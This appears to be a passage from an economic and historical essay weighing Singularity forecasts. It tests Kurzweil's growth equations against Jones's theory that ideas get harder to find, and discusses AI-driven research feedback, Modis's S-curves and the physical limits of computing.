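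Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration. Garfinkel's main alternative, a series of separate exponentials, has more adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. It also fits badly after 1500, where the data are best and growth plainly accelerated. Christiano puts little trust in the archaeological figures, which infer population from the number of dated remains, because changes in how people live also affect what they leave behind.

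In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman points out that a singularity does not require b = 1, since any b above zero makes the model reach infinity at some date. He accepts that growth may have come in bursts, but adds that bursts of the kind Hanson describes would also lead towards a singularity, because each new growth mode would arrive sooner than the last.

Garfinkel has the better case on the ancient data. Without them, the evidence for self-acceleration is essentially the five centuries since 1500, which include only one Industrial Revolution. That is too little to distinguish a law of growth from a single event. The unreliability of the ancient data also weakens the evidence on busts, because we can't tell how much Rome's fall reduced growth without knowing the earlier growth rate.

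### The acceleration ended in a boom

The twentieth-century figures are far more reliable. The next table shows population growth from Kremer's data and output growth from De Long's series, without his adjustment for new kinds of goods.

| Decade | Population growth a year | Output growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 1930s | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 1940s | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 1950s | 1.8% | 4.6% |
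| 1960s | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 1980s | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Decade averages hide the slump of the early 1930s and the destruction of the Second World War, but they show that the population growth rate rose in every decade through the Depression and the war. It then fell after one of the greatest booms in history. Roodman dates the peak to 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and says the rate had halved by 2020. Kremer's regression would have predicted more than 4 percent for 2020.

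The fall in output growth in the 1970s is harder to interpret because it coincided with the 1973 oil shock. But population growth had begun to slow before then, and no plague, war or depression explains that slowdown.

Kremer attributes the end of accelerating population growth to rising income. In his full model, technology improves faster as population grows, but population growth is limited because people can only have so many children. Technology eventually grows faster than population, so income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, extra income means that more children survive. At high incomes, parents' time becomes more valuable and education costs more, so they have fewer children.

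This undermines the argument that growth will lead to a Singularity because it has survived busts. On these figures, the most violent shocks on record delayed world population growth but didn't stop it from accelerating, and prosperity later ended the acceleration. A forecaster in 1960 who had checked only how the curve behaved in disasters would have judged the acceleration resilient, yet it ended within a decade.

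Slowdowns can end. A comment on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* calls the present one unprecedented, because world output has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6 percent to 3.5 percent. De Long's figures, if they can be trusted, show a similar slowdown earlier, when world output doubled between 1000 and 500 BC and then took about 1,300 years to double again. The present slowdown differs because its cause, slowing population growth, is known and still at work. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion later this century.

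The consequences for technology depend on whether ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones proposed that they do, in which case technology can keep growing at a steady rate only while the population grows too. With the values Kremer derives for this version, technology grows in the long run at twice the rate of population. If the population stopped growing, technical progress would then gradually come to a halt instead of accelerating toward a Singularity.

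### Could machines take the place of people?

The usual reply is that only one part of the feedback has stopped. People still have ideas and ideas still raise output, but extra output no longer produces extra people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years. If machines could do researchers' work, extra output could buy more machines, whose ideas would raise output further. Copying a program is also much faster than raising a child. Roodman likewise considers AI the most plausible channel for another explosion.

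This reply relies on a mechanism, so it does not need the old population curve to continue. That makes it stronger than an extrapolation, but it also means the historical record can't support it. Ten thousand years of data, even if they were accurate, cover only human inventors, so we need present evidence on AI to judge whether machines can replace enough of the work in research.

The new feedback, which runs through machine researchers, would also be exposed to busts in a way the old one was not. Births did not depend on investors, and population recovered after the Black Death because survivors had land and knew how to farm it. Machine researchers need chips, power stations and electricity, which somebody has to pay for before the machines produce any ideas.

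## Models of self-accelerating growth, and what a spending cut does in them

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (Kurzweil, 2005) uses equations to explain why computing should grow double exponentially. Spending helps set the pace of progress in these equations, so a reader can use them to calculate how much damage a bust would do, although Kurzweil did not do so there.

### Kurzweil's model, line by line

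The model has two quantities. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is what people know about designing and building computers. Kurzweil assumes that

V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Twice the knowledge makes computers twice as good, and computers that are twice as good let people learn twice as fast. Kurzweil considers the first assumption conservative, because a better chip design and a faster algorithm multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. Putting the first line into the second gives

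dW/dt = c₁ × c₂ × W

Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so its solution is an ordinary exponential, W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting level.

Kurzweil thought the data showed something faster, so he added N, the resources that people spend on computing. He assumed that N also grows exponentially, as c₃ × e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows with the total amount of computing, which is spending times power per unit of cost:

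dW/dt = c₂ × N × V = c₁ × c₂ × N × W

The solution has one exponential inside another, which makes it a double exponential:

W = W₀ × exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t))

Dividing the equation for dW/dt by W gives the growth rate of knowledge:

growth rate = c₁ × c₂ × N

The feedback between knowledge and computers therefore produces steady exponential growth by itself, and the growth rate rises only if spending (N) rises.

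In an earlier version of the model, in the 2001 essay, Kurzweil gives the solution as V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc×t))^(Cd×t) and mistakenly calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals Ca × Cb^(Cc×Cd×t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, while the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. If both curves grow by 10 percent a year in year 10 and 20 percent in year 20, the t-squared curve grows by 40 percent in year 40 and the double exponential by 80 percent. The mistake didn't affect his forecasts, because he took those from the formula he had fitted to his 49 machines, which is a true double exponential.

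### A three-year cut in spending

Suppose spending on computing is constant and knowledge grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.35 a year, doubling about every two years. If a bust then cuts spending by 40 percent for three years, the growth rate also falls by 40 percent, to 0.21. Over those three years knowledge grows 1.9-fold instead of 2.9-fold, leaving it about a third lower than it would have been.

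When spending recovers, growth returns to 0.35 a year, but nothing in the equation makes up the missing growth, so computing reaches every later milestone 1.2 years late. To close the gap, buyers would have to spend 40 percent more than before for another three years. The model therefore does not support Kurzweil's statement, in the same appendix, that the economy "snaps back".

If spending never recovers, growth stays at 0.21 a year and the doubling time lengthens from two years to 3.3. After 20 years, computing power is about one-sixteenth of what it would have been. A threshold that was 20 years away is now 33 years away. This is awkward for Kurzweil, because in his equation growth is slower whenever spending stays down.

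If this equation is right, Jurvetson's claim that progress is not coupled to the economy is wrong, because a 1 percent fall in spending slows progress by 1 percent at once. Kurzweil could still be right that the Depression left no visible mark. At the growth rate his fitted formula gives for the early 1930s, about 0.25 a year, halving spending on calculating machines for four years would have set progress back by about a fifth of a power of ten, which is too little to see on his chart.

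The equation probably ties progress too closely to spending during short busts, as the continued gains in transistor density after the dot-com crash suggest. Kurzweil's N combines spending on research with spending on machines, and the equation has no delay between research and the sale of the resulting chips.

His appendix also contains another route to a double exponential, with no spending in it. Here knowledge grows faster because people and machines share it over networks:

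dW/dt = W + W × ln W

The growth rate is 1 + ln W, which depends only on how much people already know. A cut in spending can't slow this kind of growth, as Jurvetson claimed, but only because Kurzweil left spending out. He presents the two derivations as support for the same curve, but they imply different effects of a bust, and a good fit to the curve isn't evidence for one over the other.

### How much research Moore's law takes

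The version with spending also wrongly implies that spending on computing roughly doubled between 1945 and 2005, as Kurzweil's fitted growth rate did. He puts that spending at about a trillion dollars a year when he wrote, so the world would have spent nearly half a trillion dollars on computing in 1945, the year before ENIAC. Actual spending must have grown far faster than that without raising the growth rate in proportion, so something was holding the growth rate back.

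Four economists have measured what it was. In letters of their own, the equation tested by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, is the same as Kurzweil's:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, like Kurzweil's c₁ × c₂. A fixed number of researchers can then keep a technology growing exponentially forever, and a larger number makes it grow faster.

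Bloom and colleagues measured research effort on computer chips by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers, then dividing the total by the average earnings of American men with university degrees. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. Dividing by the price of goods instead would have made research effort seem to grow just because researchers' pay rose faster than prices. The method also gives less weight to less talented recruits, who earn less.

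The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady logarithmic rate of about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. If it had stayed constant, the annual growth rate would have risen from 0.35 to 6.3, and transistor counts would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

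The size of the fall depends on which firms' research is counted. Companies like IBM and Samsung make many things besides processors, so Bloom and colleagues tried weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. Their alternative estimates for the whole industry run from 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly measures the growth of one firm. Missing records from the early years would exaggerate the fall, so they took care to include firms that have since disappeared. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, in which case doubling their number would less than double the ideas they find. Halving the growth of research effort to allow for this, which Bloom and colleagues call an extreme adjustment, still leaves a clear decline.

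They found much the same in most other areas they studied. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5 percent a year, though it rose slightly on one of two measures for cotton. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slipped, so research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

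### Jones's theory of growth

Charles Jones, one of the four, had proposed a theory in 1995 that fits these findings. He replaced constant research productivity with a term that shrinks as technology advances:

growth rate of A = α × S / A^β

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. This is Kurzweil's equation when β is zero, but when β is above zero, each advance increases the research effort needed for the next one of the same percentage.

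Steady growth is still possible if research effort grows fast enough. When A grows at a steady rate, research productivity falls at β times that rate, and effort has to rise by the same percentage to compensate:

growth rate of A = growth rate of S / β

For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 percent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is above 3. Bloom and colleagues point out that, by this measure, ideas get harder to find more slowly in semiconductors than in any other field. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly each year because strong demand paid for a huge expansion of research.

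If research effort on chips held steady instead of growing, the growth rate of transistor counts would be 0.35/(1 + 0.07t) after t years, halving in 14 years. In 20 years transistor counts would rise 80-fold instead of 1,100-fold. A forecaster who extends a smooth curve is therefore implicitly forecasting that research budgets will keep rising. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, similarly argues that US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for over 50 years because education improved, less talent was wasted, and a rising share of the world's people and money went into research. None of these trends can continue forever, so growth could slow markedly.

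A bust has different effects in the two theories. The table uses the numbers for chips. Kurzweil's equation gives growth of 0.35 a year with constant spending, while Jones's needs spending to rise by 7 percent a year to give the same growth.

| What happens to spending | Kurzweil's equation | Jones's equation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 40% below its old path for three years, then returns to it | Technology is a third lower for good, or 1.2 years late | Technology is a third lower when the cut ends, 17% lower ten years later and 9% lower after twenty |
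| Stays 40% below its old path for good | Growth stays at 0.21 a year | Growth falls to 0.21 a year and slowly returns to 0.35, but technology ends up 7.3 years late |
| Stops growing | Growth stays at 0.35 a year | Growth halves in 14 years and keeps falling |

The three-year cut causes a lasting loss in Kurzweil's equation but only a temporary dip in Jones's. In Jones's equation, A^β rises in proportion to all the research ever done. As research expands, the amount lost to the cut becomes an ever smaller share of the total, just as a few missing years of production do under Wright's law. Researchers after the cut also face easier problems than they would have without it, because the easy ideas have not yet been found.

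A technology that returns to its old path after a bust behaves as if ideas get harder to find. If they didn't, the gap would stay open, and if ideas got easier to find, as in hyperbolic growth, the gap would widen. American output per hour returned to its 1920s trend after the Depression, which in these models counts against self-accelerating growth and so reverses one of Kurzweil's arguments. It isn't strong evidence, since recoveries can have other causes, such as a stock of ideas that firms had not yet used. But anyone who argues from such a recovery that growth will accelerate without limit needs a model in which both happen, and neither of these models produces both.

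### Whether better tools make up the difference

The usual answer to Jones is that research tools get cheaper even as the problems get harder. Kurzweil made this argument in 2001, using the example of computer-aided design, in which each generation of computers helps engineers design the next one more quickly.

The figures from Bloom and colleagues already include this effect up to 2014. In 1971 engineers drew parts of their chips by hand, and by 2014 they had software that laid out billions of transistors. Anything that made engineers more effective would have raised measured research productivity, but productivity still fell 18-fold. Design tools helped, but far too little to offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

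AI might be different because it could do the research itself, as Jones acknowledges. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts his equation to test this by calculating how much faster new ideas arrive when the existing stock of ideas is 1 percent larger and the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. If the answer is less than 1 percent, growth fades unless somebody keeps adding inputs. If it is more than 1 percent, growth speeds up without help, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, a case the paper describes as a knife-edge. Kurzweil's equation with constant spending is an example of this case. For chips, β = 0.2 gives 0.8 percent.

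In AI research, a better algorithm also produces a more capable model, which then helps to find the next algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They estimate that each additional point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers can reach a given capability with correspondingly less computing. They also estimate that, over time, algorithmic efficiency grows about as fast as research effort. So the loop sustains itself if each new point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive, which is enough to produce the next point.

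Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent a point, compounded. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that the newer Claude models made them about four times as productive. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach 15 percent a point. On these numbers, AI tools offset a little more than half of the growing difficulty of AI research.

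I would not rely on the exact fraction, and neither do Cunningham and colleagues. They think engineers very likely overstate their gains, and that writing code faster speeds up only part of research. They also think the gain per point is rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future. Nobody outside the AI companies has good data on the term that matters most. Still, tools that offset half of a difficulty do far more than past design software did, and this is the best case anyone has made that Jones's theory may stop applying.

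A boom could survive a freeze in funding if its acceleration is self-sustaining, but otherwise it slows down when funding stops growing. Checking whether AI research is above or below the 15 percent line would therefore also help predict how much a bust would hurt it.

A freeze might do more damage than that test implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that many new algorithms help only with more computing. Their appendix sets out an extreme version, in which capability depends on whichever is scarcer, good algorithms or the computing to run them. If the computing stopped growing, better algorithms would soon add nothing. Real AI development probably lies somewhere between this case and the simple one.

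The acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use half of the computing, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that step's computing to zero, the total only halves, and progress stalls until they learn to improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise places the change at a threshold in the strength of the feedback rather than at any level of intelligence. Its model includes the delay between doing research and putting it to use, which Kurzweil's model omits.

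### From steady growth to a Singularity

Exponential growth through every bust would not by itself put a technology on course for a Singularity. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten explains why in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. A savings account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially, but nobody expects it to explode. Exponential growth has no special moment, because the curve looks the same from any point on it.

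Kurzweil agrees that growth rates stay mathematically finite and only look infinite. His fitted formula gives computing per dollar a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2045. The shorter doubling time does not by itself single out 2045 as the date of a Singularity, so predicting one for that year requires a further claim about what the computing will do.

Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, and concludes that one year would be like a millennium. His conclusion assumes that discoveries increase in proportion to the amount of thinking.

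Felten doubts it. In a second CITP post, he notes that chess programs improved in an almost straight line for over 30 years, while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing better machines is like this, a tenfold rise in a machine's intelligence, from 10 to 100 on some scale, would only double the yearly improvement it can make to its successor, and a rise to 1,000 would only triple it. Intelligence would then grow barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds this plausible but claims only that an explosion isn't certain.

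Paul Christiano, in a comment on Felten's first post, disputed its claim that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially, arguing that population and output did so for most of history. He added that if growth rates rose to 10 or 100 percent a year, most people would call that a singularity even though nothing became infinite. This is a fair point about the word, but it does not address Felten's doubt about machine design.

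Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, have the fullest data on how much results improve with more computing. They collected records of performance and computing use in five fields and estimated what a tenfold increase in computing brings:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points |
| Go | 246 rating points |
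| Weather forecasts three days ahead | One-third of a degree |
| Prediction of protein shapes | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells, before wells get harder to find |

In each field, steady gains required exponential growth in computing. Chess programs used about 100 million times as much computing in 2019 as in 1957. Thompson and colleagues attribute between 49 and 94 percent of the differences in performance across the fields to computing, and 88 percent in chess. The chess figure is probably too high, because programs and computers improved together for sixty years and a regression can't cleanly separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues also mention a study according to which a modern chess program would have played at world-champion level on an ordinary computer from 1994.

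Chess is also a weaker example for Felten than it looks, because ratings use a logarithmic scale. A rating lead of 242 points means scoring about 80 percent, or odds of four to one, and another 242 points multiplies the odds by four again. Measured by odds, exponential growth in computing brings exponential improvement, so the straight line comes partly from the rating scale. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because their errors are measured in degrees, which is a linear scale.

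Where results depend this weakly on computing, a cut in computing does little harm and a boom does little good. With 40 percent less computing, a chess program would lose about 54 points, or roughly a year and a half of normal progress. The same cut would make weather forecasts worse by less than a tenth of a degree.

Unlike chess, oil exploration gets harder over time, because the easy wells run out. If BP's computing stays the same, its success rate falls by 14 percentage points a year. By these estimates, BP has to double its computing every year to keep finding oil as often as before, and three years without an increase would lower its success rate by 42 percentage points. A chess team that loses its funding therefore keeps the level it has reached, while an oil company that loses its funding finds oil less often.

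## S-curves and physical limits

Growth that uses up its own resources eventually slows, as oil production does when the easily reached deposits run out. Rabbits on an island, like those in Kurzweil's example, multiply until they eat the grass faster than it grows back. A storm that kills half the rabbits delays the end of growth by about one doubling time, but it doesn't change how many rabbits the island can feed. If technology grows like this, its survival of past busts is a poor guide to its future.

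### How little early data reveal about a ceiling

In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth slows as the available room fills up:

growth rate = r × (1 − X/M)

X is the current level, M is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when X is tiny. The table shows a rabbit population that starts with one pair and doubles every year at first, under four assumptions about how many pairs the island can feed.

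| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,800 | 31,700 | 7,660 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,050,000 | 512,000 | 9,910 | 999 |

In year five, an observer would need to count the rabbits to within 3 percent to notice the lowest ceiling and to within 0.3 percent to notice the next one.

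When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 1/(1 − p) times as high as the S-curve. The exponential is 15 percent higher when the S-curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling, and three times as high when it is at two-thirds. Some estimates for 1920s calculators are uncertain by a factor of three, so a single machine of that kind could be two-thirds of the way to a ceiling without anyone noticing. A slowdown would be easier to detect with data from many machines.

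An error in estimating the ceiling affects the predicted level at which growth flattens more than the predicted date. If the ceiling is a thousand times higher than estimated, growth flattens only about ten doublings later. That is about ten years for a rabbit population that doubles every year and 20 years for a technology that doubles every two years.

### Modis's S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting firm in Switzerland, has made the most detailed case that technological growth levels off. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues that every natural growth process follows an S-curve. Modis fitted logistic curves to American oil production, transistor counts, world population and other series, and estimated how far up its curve each one was when it began to affect society seriously. Oil, transistors and population had reached between 7 and 13 percent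 of their ceilings. He concludes that a trend just becoming important can grow at most 14-fold, far too little for a Singularity.

More than a decade of later data now allows a test of his curves.

| Quantity | Modis's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World population | About 9 billion in 2040 | 8.2 billion in 2025, in line with the forecast |
| Transistors on a processor | At most eight times the 2012 level | A 2023 laptop chip from Apple had 92 billion, about 30 times as many as Intel's Poulson, the 2012 chip he cited |
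| American crude oil | Total output nearing a ceiling, so yearly output keeps falling | Yearly output rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to about 13 million in 2023, above the 1970 peak |
| Internet users outside the United States and the European Union | A ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, then a lull | Over 60 percent in 2024 |
| American economic output | Growth slows steadily from 2013 | Yearly gains in constant dollars were larger after 2013 than in the decade before |

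Only the population forecast has held up. No newer technology replaces births, and the reasons for their decline are well understood. The oil forecast failed because drillers learned to extract oil from shale, a source that could not be predicted from the earlier data. An S-curve fitted to one method does not predict what happens after another method arrives.

Modis's main evidence on economic output was that a logistic curve fitted it about three times better than an exponential, by a standard measure of error. But an exponential is the limiting case of a logistic with a very high ceiling, so a logistic can always fit at least as well. American growth had slowed since the 1960s, so any curve that allowed for slowing growth would have fitted better than an exponential.

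Modis's two fits to world population show how uncertain a ceiling can be. Twentieth-century data gave a curve that levels off at roughly the numbers demographers expect. Data from the time of Christ onward gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, which he says could be off by up to 75 percent either way. Even the bottom of that range is more than 40 times ten billion. Modis suggests that further S-curves might one day follow the present one, but a forecaster who had only the longer series would have seen no sign of the slowdown.

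### A count of historical milestones

Modis also applied S-curves to history as a whole. He combined lists of turning points, from the Big Bang to the internet, into 28 milestones. Modis says Kurzweil's 2005 book uses the same data to argue for the Singularity, which is the opposite of his own conclusion.

His method assumes that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to that time, so milestones that are closer together count as bringing more change. He fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve of an S-curve's growth at each step.

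The exponential curve predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinitely many by about 2023. The bell curve predicted them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. Modis later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones due under the exponential had appeared.

The astrophysicist Hut (2017) explains in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* why physicists distrust any forecast of infinity. An early model of the atom implied that electrons would crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, so physicists concluded that the model was wrong and developed quantum theory. This reasoning counts against hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, but not against Kurzweil's double exponential, which doesn't. Hut also thinks nobody should extrapolate exponential trends in technology beyond the range where they hold.

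Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone reached in 2023, ten years before his earlier curve predicted one. He refitted the curve to 13 milestones since the taming of fire and found that change is now at its peak, with the next milestone due around 2050.

His dates don't yet show a slowdown. The gaps between his last six milestones, from the Renaissance to AI, are about 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. They are shrinking more slowly than before, but his curve declines only in its forecast part. The result also depends on the date he gives AI. If he had chosen 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years, and the change he credits to the internet would be about 50% above the peak of his curve.

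The lists themselves are weak. Of the 128 events behind the new version, ChatGPT supplied 25, which Modis then checked, and Modis and a colleague supplied another 25. Modis has also raised the possibility that the acceleration is an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones, though he now considers this unlikely for the very largest milestones. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that his original data fit either the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) is more cautious than his earlier work and calls the future of the acceleration "an open question".

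### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answers that engineers, unlike rabbits, can switch to a new method when an old one nears its limit. He expects new methods to keep coming because technology draws on two resources he considers nearly unbounded. One is its own accumulated order, since each generation of tools helps people build the next. The other is the variety of the world around it, including human ingenuity and changing markets, which keeps supplying new options. He grants that matter and energy set a final limit but says nobody will approach it this century.

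A succession of S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth only if new methods keep arriving at the same pace and keep offering gains as large as before. No law guarantees either condition. Suppose each method improves a technology 1,000-fold and a new one takes over every 20 years. A 1,000-fold gain is about ten doublings, so the technology doubles every two years on average. If the next method takes 30 years to arrive, or improves the technology only 100-fold, the doubling time rises to about three years.

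Modis argues that successive S-curves form a larger S-curve. In his model, each method lasts longest around the middle of the larger curve, and lifetimes shorten as the whole process nears exhaustion. Kurzweil reads the same shortening as acceleration. Modis applied his model to Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had gone more than five years without a successor, while the next two versions lasted little more than half as long, so he judged Windows to be 69 to 80 percent exhausted by 2012. The one clear prediction failed when Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, though Windows was a weak test because release dates partly reflect marketing.

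### Five methods of computing, and a sixth

Kurzweil's chart shows four transitions between five technologies, and Nordhaus's figures support only part of that record. Mechanical calculation had been flat for decades before electronics replaced it. The transitions to transistors and integrated circuits came within about 20 years of the first electronic computers, with no long plateau. Two or three quick transitions are a small sample, and they all come from one field, which Kurzweil chose because its progress had continued.

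His forecast of the sixth method is a better test. In 2001 he wrote that the successor to ever smaller transistors was "obvious". He reasoned that chips were flat, so engineers would build upwards. He listed carbon nanotubes, stacked silicon, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing among the candidates.

He was right about memory. Around 2013, the cells of flash memory, which stores data in phones and laptops, had become almost too small to hold their charge reliably. Manufacturers began stacking the cells in layers, starting with 24, and some chips now have more than 300 layers. Makers of AI processors also place stacks of memory chips next to the processor, where they supply data much faster than separate memory could.

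Processors have changed less. Engineers now shape each transistor as an upright fin or a set of thin sheets, and some stack extra memory on top of a processor, but commercial chips still have only one layer of the transistors that do the calculating. Heat is the obstacle, because ten layers of busy transistors give off ten times the heat of one, and all of it has to escape through the same surface. Memory is easier to stack because most of its cells are idle at any moment. In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working processor from about 14,000 carbon nanotube transistors, but nobody sells one that competes with silicon. Optical, DNA and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary chips for general work either.

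Transistors kept shrinking after 2019, the year by which Kurzweil expected this to end, though progress became slower and more expensive. Old and new methods have overlapped, and computing has kept improving, more slowly than Kurzweil's formula requires but well past the ceiling Modis predicted.

### Trends that ended in good times

The clock speed of a processor, meaning the number of steps it takes each second, rose from 740,000 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 3.8 billion in late 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 billion. The American economy was growing when the trend broke, and the cause was physical:

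power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

As transistors shrank, their capacitance fell and engineers lowered the voltage, so they could raise the speed without making the chip hotter. By about 2004, lowering the voltage further made transistors leak current even when switched off, so engineers could no longer lower it, and raising the speed made the chip hotter.

After clock speeds stalled, manufacturers kept increasing computing power by putting several processors on one chip, and graphics processors took the idea much further. This works only for tasks that a programmer can divide. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, even a million processors can't make it more than ten times faster. AI training divides well, which is one reason it could still grow so quickly.

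Hard disks have a similar history. Around 2000, the number of bits that fit on a square inch was doubling about every year. Between 2010 and 2024, it rose less than threefold, from about 0.6 trillion to 1.7 trillion. Each bit occupies a group of magnetic grains, and when the grains are too small, heat at room temperature can flip them and erase the data. More stable materials resist this, but a normal disk head can't write on them, so manufacturers now sell disks that heat each spot with a laser as they write. Flash memory took over in phones and laptops, where speed matters most. It still costs several times as much per terabyte, so it has not restored the old trend in cheap bulk storage.

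Airliner speed stopped rising for commercial reasons. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at nearly 600. Extending that exponential trend would give more than 10,000 miles an hour by now, but new airliners are no faster than the 707. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and the extra fuel costs more than most passengers will pay to save time. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, and no airliner has replaced it. Fuel economy improved instead, and new aircraft in 2014 burned about half as much fuel per passenger as those of the late 1960s. Modis argues that computing will reach a similar ceiling when people stop wanting more of it, as they stopped wanting faster cars.

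These three examples come from a list of trends that ended, so they can't show how often trends end, just as cost databases full of successful products can't show how often progress continues. They do show that a successor may continue one use of a technology but not another.

### A capability that ended with its funding

People first orbited the Moon in December 1968 and last walked on it in December 1972. Nobody travelled beyond Earth orbit again for more than fifty years. The rockets had worked, so a physical limit did not cause the gap. NASA's inflation-adjusted spending fell by about two-thirds between 1966 and 1975. The agency cancelled its last three planned landings, and the factories stopped making the Saturn V, the rocket that had carried the crews.

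Space probes continued exploring, and by 1989 they had visited every planet out to Neptune. But no cheaper way of sending people took over, and the capability decayed as suppliers closed and engineers retired. When the United States decided to return to the Moon, NASA had to develop a new rocket and capsule. This was worse than a rate loss, in the terms used earlier, because performance fell to zero.

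Funding for Moon rockets ended because the US government had reached its goal of beating the Soviet Union to the Moon, and the 1969–70 recession was at most a minor factor. The case is still relevant to busts because it shows what can happen when a technology's only buyer stops paying. Railways and cable networks kept running after their crashes because new owners could earn money from them, whereas Moon rockets earned nothing.

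### How much energy a calculation needs

The most firmly established limit on computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs, and the gate has lost the information about which one.

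According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the number of calculations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, and at that pace it would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how many bits a processor erases in each step. On the most pessimistic assumption, that every transistor erases a bit in each step, chips were only a factor of 1,000 from the limit.

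Conventional silicon will probably reach its efficiency limit sooner than that. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) adds up the energy that chips must use to switch transistors and move data along wires. It estimates a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 calculations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times what processors achieved at the time, though the estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. A 200-fold improvement is between seven and eight doublings, which would take 12 years at the old pace, or 23 years (until about 2046) if efficiency doubled every three years.

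These limits allow machines to match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^16 calculations per second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a chip at the silicon limit would do the same number of calculations on about 2 watts. This comparison treats a 4-bit calculation as equivalent to an event in the brain, which may not be right.

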